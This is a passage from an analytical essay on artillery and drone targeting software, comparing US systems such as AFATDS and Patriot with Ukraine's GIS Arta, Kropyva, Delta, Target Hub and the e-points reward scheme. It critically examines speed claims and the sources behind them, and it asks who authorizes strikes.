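Operators also said they identified a target by making a first guess, then looking for information that would confirm or disprove it. They checked how recent the information was, how precise the location was, and how sure they were of the identity, and asked for more information if any of these fell short. This often took so long that they lost the chance to attack. Sometimes they found an option outside the list of weapons and targets, such as destroying a bridge ahead of a vehicle instead of the vehicle itself.

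### How far this applies to artillery

In most fire missions, a person has identified the target before AFATDS matches it to a weapon. A poor match may waste shells or let the target survive. Patriot's software, however, could misidentify a friendly aircraft as a target. An artillery officer who doubts a report can also radio the observer to ask what they see, and often has more than a minute to do it.

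The difference is smaller at headquarters. An officer reviewing a request sees the word "tank" and a map reference and, like the Patriot crew looking at a missile symbol, cannot tell from the screen whether the label is right. An officer who has approved hundreds of correct requests may also stop looking closely. None of these experiments tested that, so applying their results to artillery officers is a reasonable guess.

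Radar-directed artillery resembles Patriot much more closely. In the 4th Infantry Division's automatic attacks on enemy guns, as with Patriot, nobody had to identify the target. Merged radar detections could place the target on empty ground, somewhat as interference made a false missile appear on Patriot's screens. If no intervention point is set, such a mission resembles Patriot's automatic mode, except that nobody has to be watching.

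The Patriots near Karbala were defending the Third Infantry Division, whose own "at my command" missions needed a separate order to fire. The division could therefore get ready while somebody checked again. Patriot was less safe because, with its launchers on standby and its software in automatic mode, the order to get ready was also the order to fire.

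## GIS Arta and Kropyva in Ukraine

Large contractors built AFATDS and Patriot for the U.S. Army, but volunteers wrote much of Ukraine's artillery software, for ordinary phones and tablets, after Russia attacked Crimea and the Donbas in 2014. Two of the best-known programs are GIS Arta ("Geographic Information System Art for Artillery") and Kropyva ("nettle"). Writers have compared both to Uber, which matches passengers with nearby drivers. Public accounts disagree about whether the software chooses the gun, as the comparison implies.

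### The volunteers and their programs

In the first year of fighting, Russian forces combined drones, electronic warfare and artillery, and could shell a position within 15 minutes of finding it. Fontanellaz, a Swiss military historian, attributes 80 percent of Ukrainian losses in that period to Russian artillery. The Ukrainian army was so short of money that its ministry accepted help from volunteer groups. Its guns were mostly old and slow, and many Ukrainian maps were out of date, according to Kobzan, a university lecturer serving in the army (*GIS for the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, 2022).

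Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer, wrote one of the early programs, Ukrop, which calculates gun settings. He later started ArtOS, which students and professional programmers developed at the Noosphere Engineering School in Dnipro. According to the project's website, the battery commander's terminal sends a target to the senior battery officer, whose terminal calculates the settings and passes them to the gun commanders. In the U.S. Army's terms, most of this is technical fire direction.

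Several accounts also credit Sherstyuk with GIS Arta, probably by mistake. Daily Kos did so when summarizing a Twitter thread, and New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) added that GIS Arta evolved from ArtOS. But dev.ua's profile of Sherstyuk, *Ukrainian developer invested over $100,000 in MilTech applications*, lists five of his programs, not including GIS Arta. According to Kim's article in a Korean newspaper, *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, the Times of London quoted two other people, Volodymyr and Viktor, as GIS Arta's developers.

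Kropyva came from Army SOS, a volunteer group that started by taking food to soldiers and civilians in the Donbas and turned to technology in 2015. Stand With Ukraine's *Ukraine Army SOS* names the programmer Yuri Dobronravin as the team's leader. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software* reports nearly 200,000 installations.

| Program | Developer | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrop | Yaroslav Sherstyuk | Calculates gun settings and records targets |
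| ArtOS | Noosphere Engineering School, with Sherstyuk | Passes targets and gun settings within a battery |
| GIS Arta | A team that includes Volodymyr and Viktor | Shows targets on a shared map and helps match them with weapons |
| Kropyva | Army SOS | Shows a map, calculates gun settings and shares targets between tablets |

Kropyva began as a ballistic calculator and later gained other functions. Soldiers mark objects on a map that works offline and quickly send the data to others nearby, but not to neighboring battalions, according to a summary in Ukraine's Arms Monitor of a 2025 report by the security expert Kateryna Aniskina. A Kropyva user might therefore not learn that a neighboring battalion had a better-placed gun. Aniskina found no command functions in the program at this level. Army SOS also offers a headquarters version that puts the information from front-line tablets on one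 large screen, according to Militarnyi's *Volunteers to provide 100 Kropyva command and control systems*.

Writers have linked a famous hacking story to different programs. In 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that Russian hackers had hidden malware in a counterfeit copy of an app for the D-30 howitzer (Fortune, 2016). The military commentator Trent Telenko later treated the app as GIS Arta and said the hack never happened. Fontanellaz seems to have taken the app for Kropyva.

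### One request through GIS Arta

This invented example uses several public accounts to build a plausible sequence, because no single account covers a request from start to finish. A drone crew sees an armored vehicle under some trees.

1. Someone enters the vehicle's position. Reports can also come from observers with smartphones, from laser rangefinders, from radars and from satellite images.
2. The target appears on a shared digital map. The map also shows friendly units, and it marks schools, hospitals and other civilian buildings in different colors.
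3. Artillery units have already marked themselves as available. A user selects the vehicle on the screen, and the batteries within range light up.
4. A commander sends the coordinates to one of those units.
5. The crew aims and fires. If several guns take part, the software calculates when each shell will arrive.

The source for the third step is New America, and the source for the fourth is techsvet.cz's *Říká se mu „dělostřelecký Uber"*, a Czech article based on The Times and GIS Arta's website.

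The arrival times matter because the guns may be far apart. Suppose a howitzer shell needs 40 seconds to reach the vehicle and a mortar round needs 25. If the mortar fires 15 seconds after the howitzer, both rounds land together, so the first doesn't warn the vehicle's crew of the second. Armies have long timed several batteries to hit one target at once. GIS Arta let Ukrainian units do this with single guns and mortars in different places.

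None of these accounts mentions a score like AFATDS's mission value. New America describes a rule for matching weapons to targets, under which a mortar team might be assigned soldiers in the open and an artillery unit might be assigned a vehicle. Such a rule helps find a weapon for a target, but if a drone crew reports three vehicles and only one howitzer is free, somebody still has to decide which vehicle to attack.

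### Who picks the gun

In most descriptions of GIS Arta, the software chooses the weapon for each target. *The Reason Ukraine's Use of Off-Shelf Software Is Destroying Russia's Military* (Low, 2022), a blog copy of a thread by Telenko, describes the program as assigning each target to the nearest gun, mortar, rocket launcher or drone. Kim, citing The Times, writes that it selects the most suitable weapon. These are different rules, since the nearest weapon to a tank might be a light mortar that can do little damage to it.

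Two of the accounts are internally inconsistent about whether a person or the software chooses the weapon. New America first describes an algorithm that assigns missions, then a screen on which a person picks a target and sees which batteries are in range. The Czech article says the commander sends coordinates to a particular unit, but also that GIS Arta determines the best weapon.

The developer Volodymyr discussed a Russian attempt to cross the Siverskyi Donets river in May 2022, in which Russia lost an estimated 73 tanks and armored vehicles. He confirmed that "appropriate targets were assigned to the attack means". The quotation, which was translated into English via Korean, does not identify who assigned them.

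The passages that describe what a user sees and does deserve more weight than the general ones, because a journalist who had heard the Uber comparison would tend to write "selects" and "assigns". In the passages about users, a person acts after the target is identified and before the gun fires. GIS Arta probably narrows the choice, perhaps recommends a weapon, and leaves an officer to send the mission, though that officer might do little more than tap the highlighted battery.

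### The speed claims

An early version of the most famous claim about GIS Arta appears in Telenko's thread, which Low copied on May 11, 2022. Telenko wrote that the system cut the time from request to firing from 20 minutes to 30 seconds, but gave no source. On May 14, The Times reported a cut from 20 minutes to one or two, possibly relying on the developers it had interviewed. In July, an Asia Times article quoted in Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable* (2022) gave a time of 30 to 45 seconds, also without a source.

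In July 2022, a NATO official said Ukrainian crews could prepare a PzH 2000, a German self-propelled howitzer, to fire in 50 seconds, while German and Dutch crews needed 20 minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an "Artillery Uber"* (2022).

The ArtOS project's website claimed that the program cut a battery's total working time by up to a factor of four, to two minutes (ArtOS, 2017). Noosphere had also claimed a fourfold saving in *ArtOS Software Protecting National Security* (2016). The historian Fontanellaz wrote that Kropyva cut the time to engage an unplanned target by a factor of three, to one minute.

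| Software | Claimed time | What the clock covers | Time before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIS Arta (Low) | 30 seconds | Request for fire to pulling the trigger | 20 minutes |
| GIS Arta (Kim) | 1–2 minutes | Receiving the enemy's location to starting the attack | 20 minutes |
| GIS Arta (Isegoria) | 30–45 seconds | Entering coordinates and firing | 20 minutes |
| GIS Arta (New America) | 30–45 seconds | Acquiring the target to the fire mission | Not given |
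| Ukrainian software on the PzH 2000 (Euromaidan Press) | 50 seconds | Preparing to fire | 20 minutes, for German and Dutch crews |
| ArtOS (ArtOS) | 2 minutes | The battery's total working time | About 8 minutes, by implication |
| Kropyva (Fontanellaz) | 1 minute | Engaging an unplanned target | 3 minutes, by implication |

The reported times start and end at different points in the process, and none of these accounts cites an independent timed trial. Kobzan's paper is weak support for the figure of 30 to 45 seconds, because its footnote cites a 2015 profile of Sherstyuk, who probably didn't write GIS Arta, and much of the paper's wording follows the Asia Times article. Kobzan also credits the system with an accuracy of two metres, while Asia Times put Ukrainian artillery's accuracy at 18 to 75 metres. The smaller number may describe positions on the map and the larger ones where shells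 land.

The size of the improvement depends as much on the "before" column as on the claimed times. If a mission used to take 20 minutes, cutting it to 30 seconds makes it 40 times faster. If it used to take three minutes, as Fontanellaz implies, cutting it to one is a useful but much smaller improvement. Twenty minutes is conceivable for a mission relayed by voice through several headquarters, since the two American officers' planning example allowed 15. But it is a long time just to enter coordinates and fire, and some of Isegoria's readers found the figure hard to believe.

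Suppose, as an invented example, that a 20-minute mission consists of six minutes to locate and report the target, four to decide on the attack and clear it, five to choose a gun and pass on the order, and five to calculate the settings and aim. If software reduces the last two stages to 30 seconds together, the mission still takes ten and a half minutes. The whole mission could take 30 seconds only if the first two stages were almost instant or if timing started after them.

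The PzH 2000 comparison raises the same problem. Ukrainian, German and Dutch crews use the same howitzer, so faster aiming can hardly explain a 19-minute gap. Specialists from the three countries had adapted the howitzer's software to connect to GIS Arta, according to a thread by Thomas Theiner that Low (2022) copied in June. The connection could remove some retyping and radio calls. The rest of the gap could come from checks by German and Dutch crews, or from an unfair choice of starting points for the timing.

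Telenko wrote that the U.S. Army needed five minutes in the Second World War and now needs an hour, because staff try to prevent friendly fire and military lawyers review requests. In his account, a special forces unit in Iraq cut this to 15 minutes in 2006, when it had direct access to a rocket battery without legal review and could see friendly positions through Blue Force Tracker. He wrote that legal review resumed after photographs of dead children appeared. Telenko gave no sources for these times either. But if he is roughly right, part of the difference between the two armies comes from how many people review an attack, which faster software would not change.

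### Drones, satellite links and scattered guns

Ukrainian artillery got several other things along with the software, including drones that let crews see the target and correct their fire. In an interview that Low (2023) republished, officers of the 43rd Artillery Brigade recalled that someone would describe where a shell had exploded, for example behind some vegetable gardens, and they would look for the place on Google's map. They estimated that shooting is several times less effective without an aerial view of the target. Fontanellaz credits Kropyva with making artillery about ten times more effective, but only in combination with the systematic use of drones to correct fire.

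The software also needs a connection. Kobzan named good communications and specialized mapping software as the two components of victory, and put communications first. By his count, Ukraine had received 5,000 terminals for the Starlink satellite network and expected to have about 11,000 by June 2022. GIS Arta's developers publicly thanked Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, for solving Ukraine's communications problems at the start of the full-scale war. The American brigades that went back to voice communication at the National Training Center had software but lacked a reliable connection.

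Scattering the guns helped them survive. Telenko noticed in videos and photographs from the Donbas that Ukrainian shells landed close together but came from very different directions. He concluded that guns were firing individually and moving immediately afterwards. Russian radars would then detect many single guns, each firing fewer than three shells, and no battery large enough to be worth a salvo of rockets. But Telenko also described several dug-in positions for each towed gun, which would have protected the crews regardless of the software they used.

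These changes depend on one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Guns several kilometres apart can hit a target at the same time only if their fire is timed correctly, and software calculates the timing quickly. The software needs an accurate target position, often from a drone, and a communications link to receive it. Markov (2025), in *Influence of Armed Conflicts on Methods for Determining Firing Data*, likewise attributes changes in artillery to automation combined with images from many battlefield sources.

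A fair test of the matching software would compare units that had it with units that had only the drones, satellite links and scattered guns. None of these writers reports such a comparison. American missions stayed slow even after AFATDS made matching fast, so matching alone probably accounts for less of the Ukrainian gain than the Uber comparison suggests. Volodymyr said that information about the river crossing was in GIS Arta, but he could not say that Ukrainian forces had used only GIS Arta.

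### Still no complete system

In 2022 Masliuk and two colleagues found that Ukraine's missile forces and artillery lacked a complete automated fire-control system and needed a large project to create one. Rubel and Hrytsiuk (2025) cite that finding in *Сучасний стан автоматизованих систем управління вогнем артилерійських установок*, a review of such systems in Ukraine and abroad. They describe Kropyva, one of the volunteers' programs, as easy to set up and fairly accurate. However, they base their comparison on published descriptions, without a common test, and rate most systems in words such as "high" and "fast".

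Aniskina described a "software zoo" in which Ukrainian soldiers run several programs on different devices because the programs do not work together well. Some of them therefore have the same problem as Americans who copy targets between AFATDS and other networks.

Claims about how widely the army used a program also require caution. In May 2016 Noosphere said that ArtOS was already controlling guns in the field. On October 29, 2017, its makers said they planned to test it in army units soon. Five days later President Petro Poroshenko said that more than 70 percent of Ukraine's missile and artillery forces were using it, according to ArtOS's *Petro Poroshenko, President of Ukraine* (2017). Some units may have adopted the program informally before official tests, but the three statements are still hard to reconcile.

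New systems were still appearing in 2026. In April the Ukrainian company Antabos presented KRIP-A, which connects reconnaissance, command posts and howitzers in one network. Staff plan fire missions at a command post and send them to the guns, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026), which relied on a company representative. In June a corps of the Air Assault Forces announced Prometheus, which coordinates firing units and tracks their ammunition use. Both do things that enthusiasts had credited to GIS Arta or Kropyva years earlier. These announcements suggest that the older programs had left gaps or had not reached everyone, although armies also replace software that works.

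### Who authorized fire

These accounts give much less detail about who held engagement authority. On ArtOS, targets come from the battery commander's terminal. In the Czech description of GIS Arta, a commander sends the coordinates. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' job advertisement for the 43rd Artillery Brigade, *Duty Officer, Artillery Reconnaissance Command Post*, seeks someone to accompany drone crews on missions and coordinate attacks with neighboring units. The advertisement shows that people arranged attacks between units, but not which officer could approve an attack or whether a battery could fire at a highlighted target without asking.

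It is equally unclear how fires are cleared. A map showing friendly units and hospitals helps its user avoid hitting them, if the units have reported their positions. The accounts do not describe a rule that blocks a mission near a hospital or sends it to a higher headquarters.

The shortage of ammunition gave commanders a strong reason to keep choosing targets themselves. On May 1, 2022, at about the time the Uber comparison began to spread, ArmyInform's *What Ukraine needs asap to win the war* (2022) warned that the country was quickly running out of shells for its 152 mm guns. Ukraine did not make these shells and had only what remained from the Soviet Union.

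Suppose a battery has 40 shells for the day, and drone crews find 12 targets that need eight shells each. The battery has enough shells to attack five. If software cuts each mission from 20 minutes to one minute, it can still attack only five, and it may run out of shells before the most important target appears. GIS Arta can show that all 12 targets are in range, but an officer who knows when more shells will arrive and what the infantry plans to do that afternoon is better placed to choose the five.

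Prometheus could help with that choice because it tracks ammunition. In the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *"Prometheus" brings firepower* (2026), Colonel Vitalii Serdiuk, the corps' chief of artillery, said that it helps commanders assess the situation and make decisions more quickly. By that description, commanders decide how to use the ammunition.

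## Delta and its Target Hub, 2016–2026

Delta is the Ukrainian armed forces' shared battlefield map, with added programs for video, drone flights, messages and targets. Volunteers wrote GIS Arta and Kropyva for artillery crews, whereas Delta's developers wanted to show everyone where the enemy was. For most of its history, Delta did not match targets with weapons.

### From volunteers' map to required system

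In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was flying reconnaissance drones for Ukrainian forces in the country's east. The drones found targets, but the reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time anyone could fire. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group, gave this account in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, New York Times, 2026). The group responded by building a digital map on which one person could mark a target for others to see. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a study from late 2024, dates the start of that work to 2016.

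Honchar said that NATO paid for Delta, and that the Ukrainian army largely resisted the map for years and kept using paper and radio. He also recalled using Delta inside Kyiv in early 2022 to find weak points in the Russian advance, partly from tips by residents who had watched tanks pass their houses. But The Japan Times (2022) reported in November that headquarters had deployed the system about three months earlier, for the fighting in the south, and that it had barely been tested in battle. Both accounts could be true if a few enthusiasts used Delta in Kyiv before the army as a whole did.

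The Ministry of Defence took over Delta in 2023, and Ukraine's defense agencies formally adopted it in August 2024. On August 6, 2025, Defense Minister Denys Shmyhal announced an order to introduce it at every level of the armed forces as the only source for data exchange. Rozouvan wrote in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU* that it was unclear whether Delta would become the main command system, since Kropyva was also popular. Shmyhal gave no timetable, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command*. In October 2025, Shmyhal said the deployment had reached all levels.

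Other armies now want to use Delta. In November 2026, Ukraine and Germany signed a letter of intent under which German forces can use and adapt Delta without seeing Ukraine's combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine's DELTA*, 2026). Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer of the center that develops Delta, told Allison that Ukraine plans to share the source code with partners and that he expected the first foreign users to test Delta rather than depend on it (*Countries on waiting list for Ukraine's Delta battle system*, 2026).

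### A map that left the choice to people

The original map, now called Delta Monitor, is still the center of the system. Users open it in a web browser or on a phone and choose what to display, such as trenches, drones or electronic warfare stations. Each enemy object has a classification, an image and a way to contact whoever reported it. A soldier can set an alert for a particular area or type of object. Each user's permissions determine what they can see.

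A mortar platoon and a drone crew can see the same howitzer on a map like this at the same moment, but the map does not show which of them should attack it. Both might attack, or each might leave it to the other. The people using the map had to decide by radio or chat who would attack.

Developers first automated some of the coordination between drone crews. When many crews fly over the same few kilometres, they compete for radio frequencies, and Ukrainian jammers can bring down Ukrainian drones. *Mission Control*, which CSIS compares to an Excel spreadsheet, lets operators enter the time, place and purpose of each flight so that others can plan around it. Headquarters also use it to divide up areas and routes. In 2024, operators were planning about 106,000 missions a month this way. The purpose of a flight could be a strike, but a person chose the target before entering the flight.

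In late 2024, when Delta was about eight years old, CSIS reported that developers were still working on software to follow a target from the first sighting to confirmation of its destruction.

### From a drone's video to a strike

Andreasen's 2026 article for the Modern War Institute uses an example to describe how a target moves through Delta. The example seems to combine parts of the process that Andreasen, the U.S. Army helicopter pilot who wants the Army to license the system, observed during his assignment.

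An operator picks 30 live drone videos from a much larger number, by unit and area, and watches them in *Vezha* ("tower"), Delta's video program. Meanwhile *Avengers*, the ministry's image-recognition software, searches the connected video for vehicles and equipment, and flags a probable vehicle in a video from another unit's crew.

The operator looks at the video and classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, such as "howitzer", "car" or "unknown". The operator then publishes it to a map layer with its position, the time, an image, the source and the operator's user name.

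The vehicle is in the area of the operator's own unit, and a weapon is available. The local commander has already delegated engagement authority, so nobody needs to ask a higher headquarters. If anything is unclear, the commander or the strike crew can ask the people who filmed the vehicle whether it is still moving. The strike crew checks whether it has the range, payload and time. Higher headquarters can see the same record and redirect the effort, but the report doesn't have to pass through them.

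People therefore make at least two decisions after the software flags the vehicle. One person identifies it, and another decides whether to attack it and with what. Andreasen does not describe a separate clearance-of-fires step. He writes that commanders still set boundaries, restrictions and fire-control measures, so some of the clearance presumably happens in advance, as it did with a coordinated fire line.

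At an AFATDS intervention point, a request waits for a person to act on it. In Andreasen's example, the strike does not wait for higher headquarters, so an officer at brigade who objects has to notice the vehicle on the map and speak up in time. The officers who received copies of urgent air requests in AFATDS were in much the same position.

An officer who does look, however, has far more to go on than an AFATDS operator, because a Delta user can open the image, see when it was taken and message the crew that took it. The screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw in an underground command post also showed some of the uncertainty, with frames around objects in the video colored green for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange when the two were hard to tell apart.

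### What the Avengers figures cover

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, which owns the Avengers software, says that Avengers identifies 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect each item. In *AI-Powered Battle Network*, Kohanets traces both figures to a post by Shmyhal in October 2025, when the software could not yet detect targets at night.

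If the 70 percent figure is right, Avengers misses three vehicles in ten, so crews still have to watch their own video. But the figure doesn't measure false alarms. A program could find 70 percent of the real targets while also flagging every tractor and burned-out car, and the operator would spend the day rejecting its suggestions or, worse, stop checking them carefully. To judge how much the operator's review matters, one would need to know how often Avengers' flags are wrong and how often the operator notices.

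CSIS wrote that Avengers can distinguish decoys from real equipment but gave no success rate. Andreasen, who is generally enthusiastic, still wants soldiers to train against decoys and camouflage.

The 2.2 seconds matter less than the software's ability to find vehicles that nobody would otherwise have seen, since a person cannot watch hundreds of videos. After the software flags a vehicle, people must still look at it and decide what to do, and a drone must fly there, which takes minutes.

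### Target Hub and the choice of unit

Target Hub is the part of Delta that comes closest to weapon-target pairing. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's launch statement, titled *Kateryna Chernohorenko* after the deputy minister it quotes, describes a module for creating, assigning and prioritizing targets and sharing them with neighboring units. The module also shows which targets someone is already handling. An assault brigade and an artillery brigade were among the units that advised the developers.

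Ukraine's 8th Corps tested the module in combat in the north-east for two months. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* summarizes the corps' account. A scout or drone operator enters a target in Delta, the software lists the friendly units available to attack it, and a command goes to one of them.

Some descriptions suggest that the software assigns the targets. Méheut and Konovalova write that "the system then distributes the targets" to thousands of drones. RFE/RL (2026) reports more cautiously that Target Hub *helps* distribute targets between neighboring units.

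The events Méheut and Konovalova watched differed from their summary. When a frame flashed red around a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer typed in the coordinates, and Delta marked them with a diamond on the map for every nearby unit to see. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes, and the first one missed. The duty officer, not Delta, then sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units so that they could try.

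The 8th Corps also describes people making the assignment. In its comparison with a taxi service, it wrote that "we assign the nearest available 'car'". Militarnyi describes users creating targets and assigning them to whoever will carry out the strike, and the ministry's launch statement also describes users making assignments. Based on these sources, Target Hub most likely narrows the choice to available units, and a commander or duty officer picks one.

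The design of the list could still influence that choice. If the nearest unit is at the top, a hurried officer will probably pick it, and the sorting rule will then decide most cases. None of these accounts gives the sorting rule or says whether the software considers how much ammunition a unit has left. A neighboring brigade has its own commander and its own plans for its drones, so an officer with no authority over it can only ask it to take a target. The accounts don't say who may assign it one.

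### Three days, 20 minutes and two minutes

The 8th Corps said that before Target Hub, someone had to write a target report, send it up the chain of command and wait for a decision, which sometimes took up to three days. It said a strike now takes minutes. This compares the slowest old cases with what sounds like an ordinary new one. The corps gave no averages and didn't say how many targets were involved.

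It is also doubtful how much of this gain came from software. Any messaging app can deliver a written report in seconds, so a report that sat for three days was probably waiting for an officer with the authority or the nerve to decide. Euromaidan Press links the delay to a top-heavy command culture in which junior officers fear punishment for going against a superior. A list of available units would not end the wait unless the person looking at it could also give the order, so the corps must have either delegated engagement authority or made its senior officers reply much faster.

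This fits badly with Andreasen's statement that Ukrainian practice pushes authority down to the lowest level able to act. Practice probably varies. A drone unit with its own area and weapons can work the way he describes, while a brigade that needs someone else's artillery may still have to ask for it.

Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defense minister, made a nearly identical claim about Delta as a whole. He said that before Delta, target data might have taken up to 72 hours to reach the people who would strike, and that Delta had cut the cycle to about two minutes (The Lowdown Blog, 2025, reposting a Business Insider article). If so, the 8th Corps, whose soldiers already had Delta, should not have had a three-day wait left for Target Hub to remove. At least one of these claims describes the slowest cases in some units and credits the software with ending such delays everywhere.

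Méheut and Konovalova report a more modest and more precise figure. A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps, another Ukrainian formation, told them that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to three to five. This is one officer's estimate, but the interval is clearly defined and the improvement is believable. The figure is for artillery, but on the day the Times published it, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented it as a figure for drone strikes.

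A 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia offers some outside evidence of Delta's speed. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought the system, and the drone force they joined eliminated two battalions in a day of simulated strikes, according to an article by the journalist David Kirichenko for the think tank CEPA. The Ukrainians also had years of combat experience, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the software.

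### Points for confirmed kills

Ukraine's government also uses rewards to influence which targets crews attack, without ordering individual strikes. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, or *e-points*, a unit earns points for each enemy soldier or piece of equipment it hits. It can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market, and the Ministry of Defence pays the manufacturer.

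To collect, a unit uploads video of the strike. Delta records the claim, and analysts in an office building in Kyiv watch the video, decide whether the target was damaged or destroyed, and award the points. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* and The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025) reported some of the values:

| Result | Mid-2025 (BBC) | November 2025 (The Guardian) |
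|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6, up from 2 | 12 |
| Soldier captured | 10 times the value of a kill | 120 |
| Drone operator killed | Not given | 25 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | Not given |
| Tank damaged | 20 | Not given |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | Not given |

Ukraine's government adjusted the values as the fighting changed. It raised the value of a soldier relative to a tank as Russia sent forward more small groups on foot or on motorbikes. It also made a capture worth ten kills because it wanted prisoners to exchange, and this is one of the few cases where the scheme rewards a crew for sparing someone.

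Suppose a drone crew has one drone left and can see a tank and a soldier. The drone has a 5 percent chance of destroying the tank and a 50 percent chance of killing the soldier. These probabilities are invented, and the example ignores points for damage. Destroying the tank earns 40 points, so attacking it earns 40 × 0.05 = 2 points on average. Killing the soldier originally earned 2 points, so attacking him earned 2 × 0.5 = 1 point on average, and a crew that wanted points would attack the tank. If the kill earns 6 points, attacking the soldier earns 3 on average, and if it earns 12, the average is 6. In both cases the same crew would attack the soldier instead, without being given a new order.

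The points work like the target values in the weapon-target assignment formula, or the values from 0 to 100 in AFATDS. But an AFATDS commander sets values for one battle and can change them the same day. Ukraine's cabinet agrees on e-points for the whole front, even though a tank may be an urgent threat in one sector and likely to be destroyed soon in another. The formula also adds up value across all the targets, while a unit gains only from its own confirmed hits. Under the original rules, a crew that found a howitzer it could not reach earned no points for helping a neighboring unit destroy it.

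The government has fixed part of that problem by awarding points for other kinds of work. Reconnaissance units now earn points when they mark a target on the map and another unit's drone hits it. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, called this "Uber targeting". The scheme also expanded to artillery and to supply missions by ground robots, for which Delta calculates the points automatically once someone verifies the result, according to ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026). In March 2026 the ministry added snipers and small air-defense units, according to Литвин's *У 2026 році Міноборони покращило стимулювання захисників* (2026).

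A target's point value can reflect more than its importance. Under the most recent change, which the news agency Ukrinform reported on December 5, 2026, air-defense units would earn five times as many points for shooting down a jet-powered Shahed attack drone as for an ordinary one. The ministry explained that at first only aircraft could shoot down the jet-powered drones effectively, but that units now had fast interceptor drones and automatic turrets. It wanted the points to encourage units to use them.

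#### Whether the points change behavior

Fedorov told the BBC that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." His best evidence is that drone teams in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025. The Guardian reports that Russian casualties that month were twice those of the previous October, and attributes the increase partly to the doubled reward for hitting infantry.

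The number of drone units in the competition also grew, from 95 in August to 400 by early November, according to Ukrainian officials, and some of the new units may have joined in time for September's count. Russia was also sending more infantry, which is why the reward had gone up. Either change could have raised the count even if crews chose targets as they had before. The points probably influence crews, since many units are short of drones and can use points to get them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) gives Fedorov's figure for deliveries that year and puts participation at 95 percent of drone units. But nobody has published a comparison that would measure the effect, such as what crews attacked in the weeks just before and just after a change in point values.

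Soldiers disagree about the scheme. One from the 22nd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that it motivated worn-out men, and one from the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade said it helped make up for lost equipment. Another, Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that others had already disabled. A second strike can make military sense, because the enemy can repair a damaged tank. But the price list also gives crews a reason to make second strikes that serve no military purpose, which Target Hub is partly meant to prevent.

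Commanders insisted that orders come before points. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, said his crews sometimes have to destroy low-value targets because the battle requires it. Andriy Poltoratskyi, another drone commander, said the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. If they are right, the points matter most in quieter hours, when a crew has several possible targets and no instructions about which to hit. The effect can still build up over time. Fedorov described a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill more infantry. A unit that spends a month on necessary tasks that earn few points would have fewer drones the next month.

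The analysts in Kyiv also review strikes, and they may look more carefully than anyone did beforehand. But they see the video too late to stop the attack, and according to published descriptions, their job is to establish what a unit hit and who deserves the credit.

### Counting the strikes

Most of the figures about Delta come from the ministry that owns it or from soldiers who like it, and the ministry's totals are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 Shmyhal said that Delta supported strikes on more than 2,000 targets a day and had helped verify and destroy more than half a million in the past year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025). Two months later, according to Kohanets's report, he gave a total of 130,000 verified targets "since its launch". One of these totals is badly wrong unless "launch" means the August order, in which case 63 days at 2,000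 targets a day would make 126,000.

Confirmed drone strikes rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. If the monthly count rose evenly, the six-month total would be about 918,000. The same statement counts only 820,000 reports on the results of attacks in a whole year, perhaps because one report can cover several hits.

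These numbers grew partly because record-keeping expanded. In early 2026 Mission Control replaced two paper forms for reporting drone missions. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026), citing the ministry, reports that soldiers entered about 196,000 mission results a month at the start of the year and more than 1.8 million in September. Many Ukrainian crews had previously recorded their missions elsewhere, so the number of missions flown surely did not grow ninefold.

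The verified strikes are better evidence than most wartime claims, because analysts check a video of each one. But crews and ministers both benefit from a high count, and the totals include enemy drones shot down and hits on shelters. The totals also do not record how many of the targets went through Target Hub, so they cannot be used to judge whether its list of available units improved anyone's choice of unit.

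### Wrong markers and lost connections

Delta never deletes data, which helps users work out where a Russian battery tends to hide but also fills the map with objects that have since moved. Users were adding information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month in 2024, and on 8 million objects of all kinds by mid-2026. They can filter the map by time and status, but a user who forgets to may send a drone to a position the target has left.

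An object's history can also prevent mistakes. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the record of a Russian howitzer, which listed the time of the first sighting, the number of attacks and the units that made them, so the next crew could see whether the howitzer was already out of action. AFATDS recommends denying a second report of the same target, but Delta users can attach it to the first, where it may confirm or correct the classification. This works only if they recognize that both reports describe the same target. If they create two markers, one may show that a crew is on its way while the other still looks unassigned.

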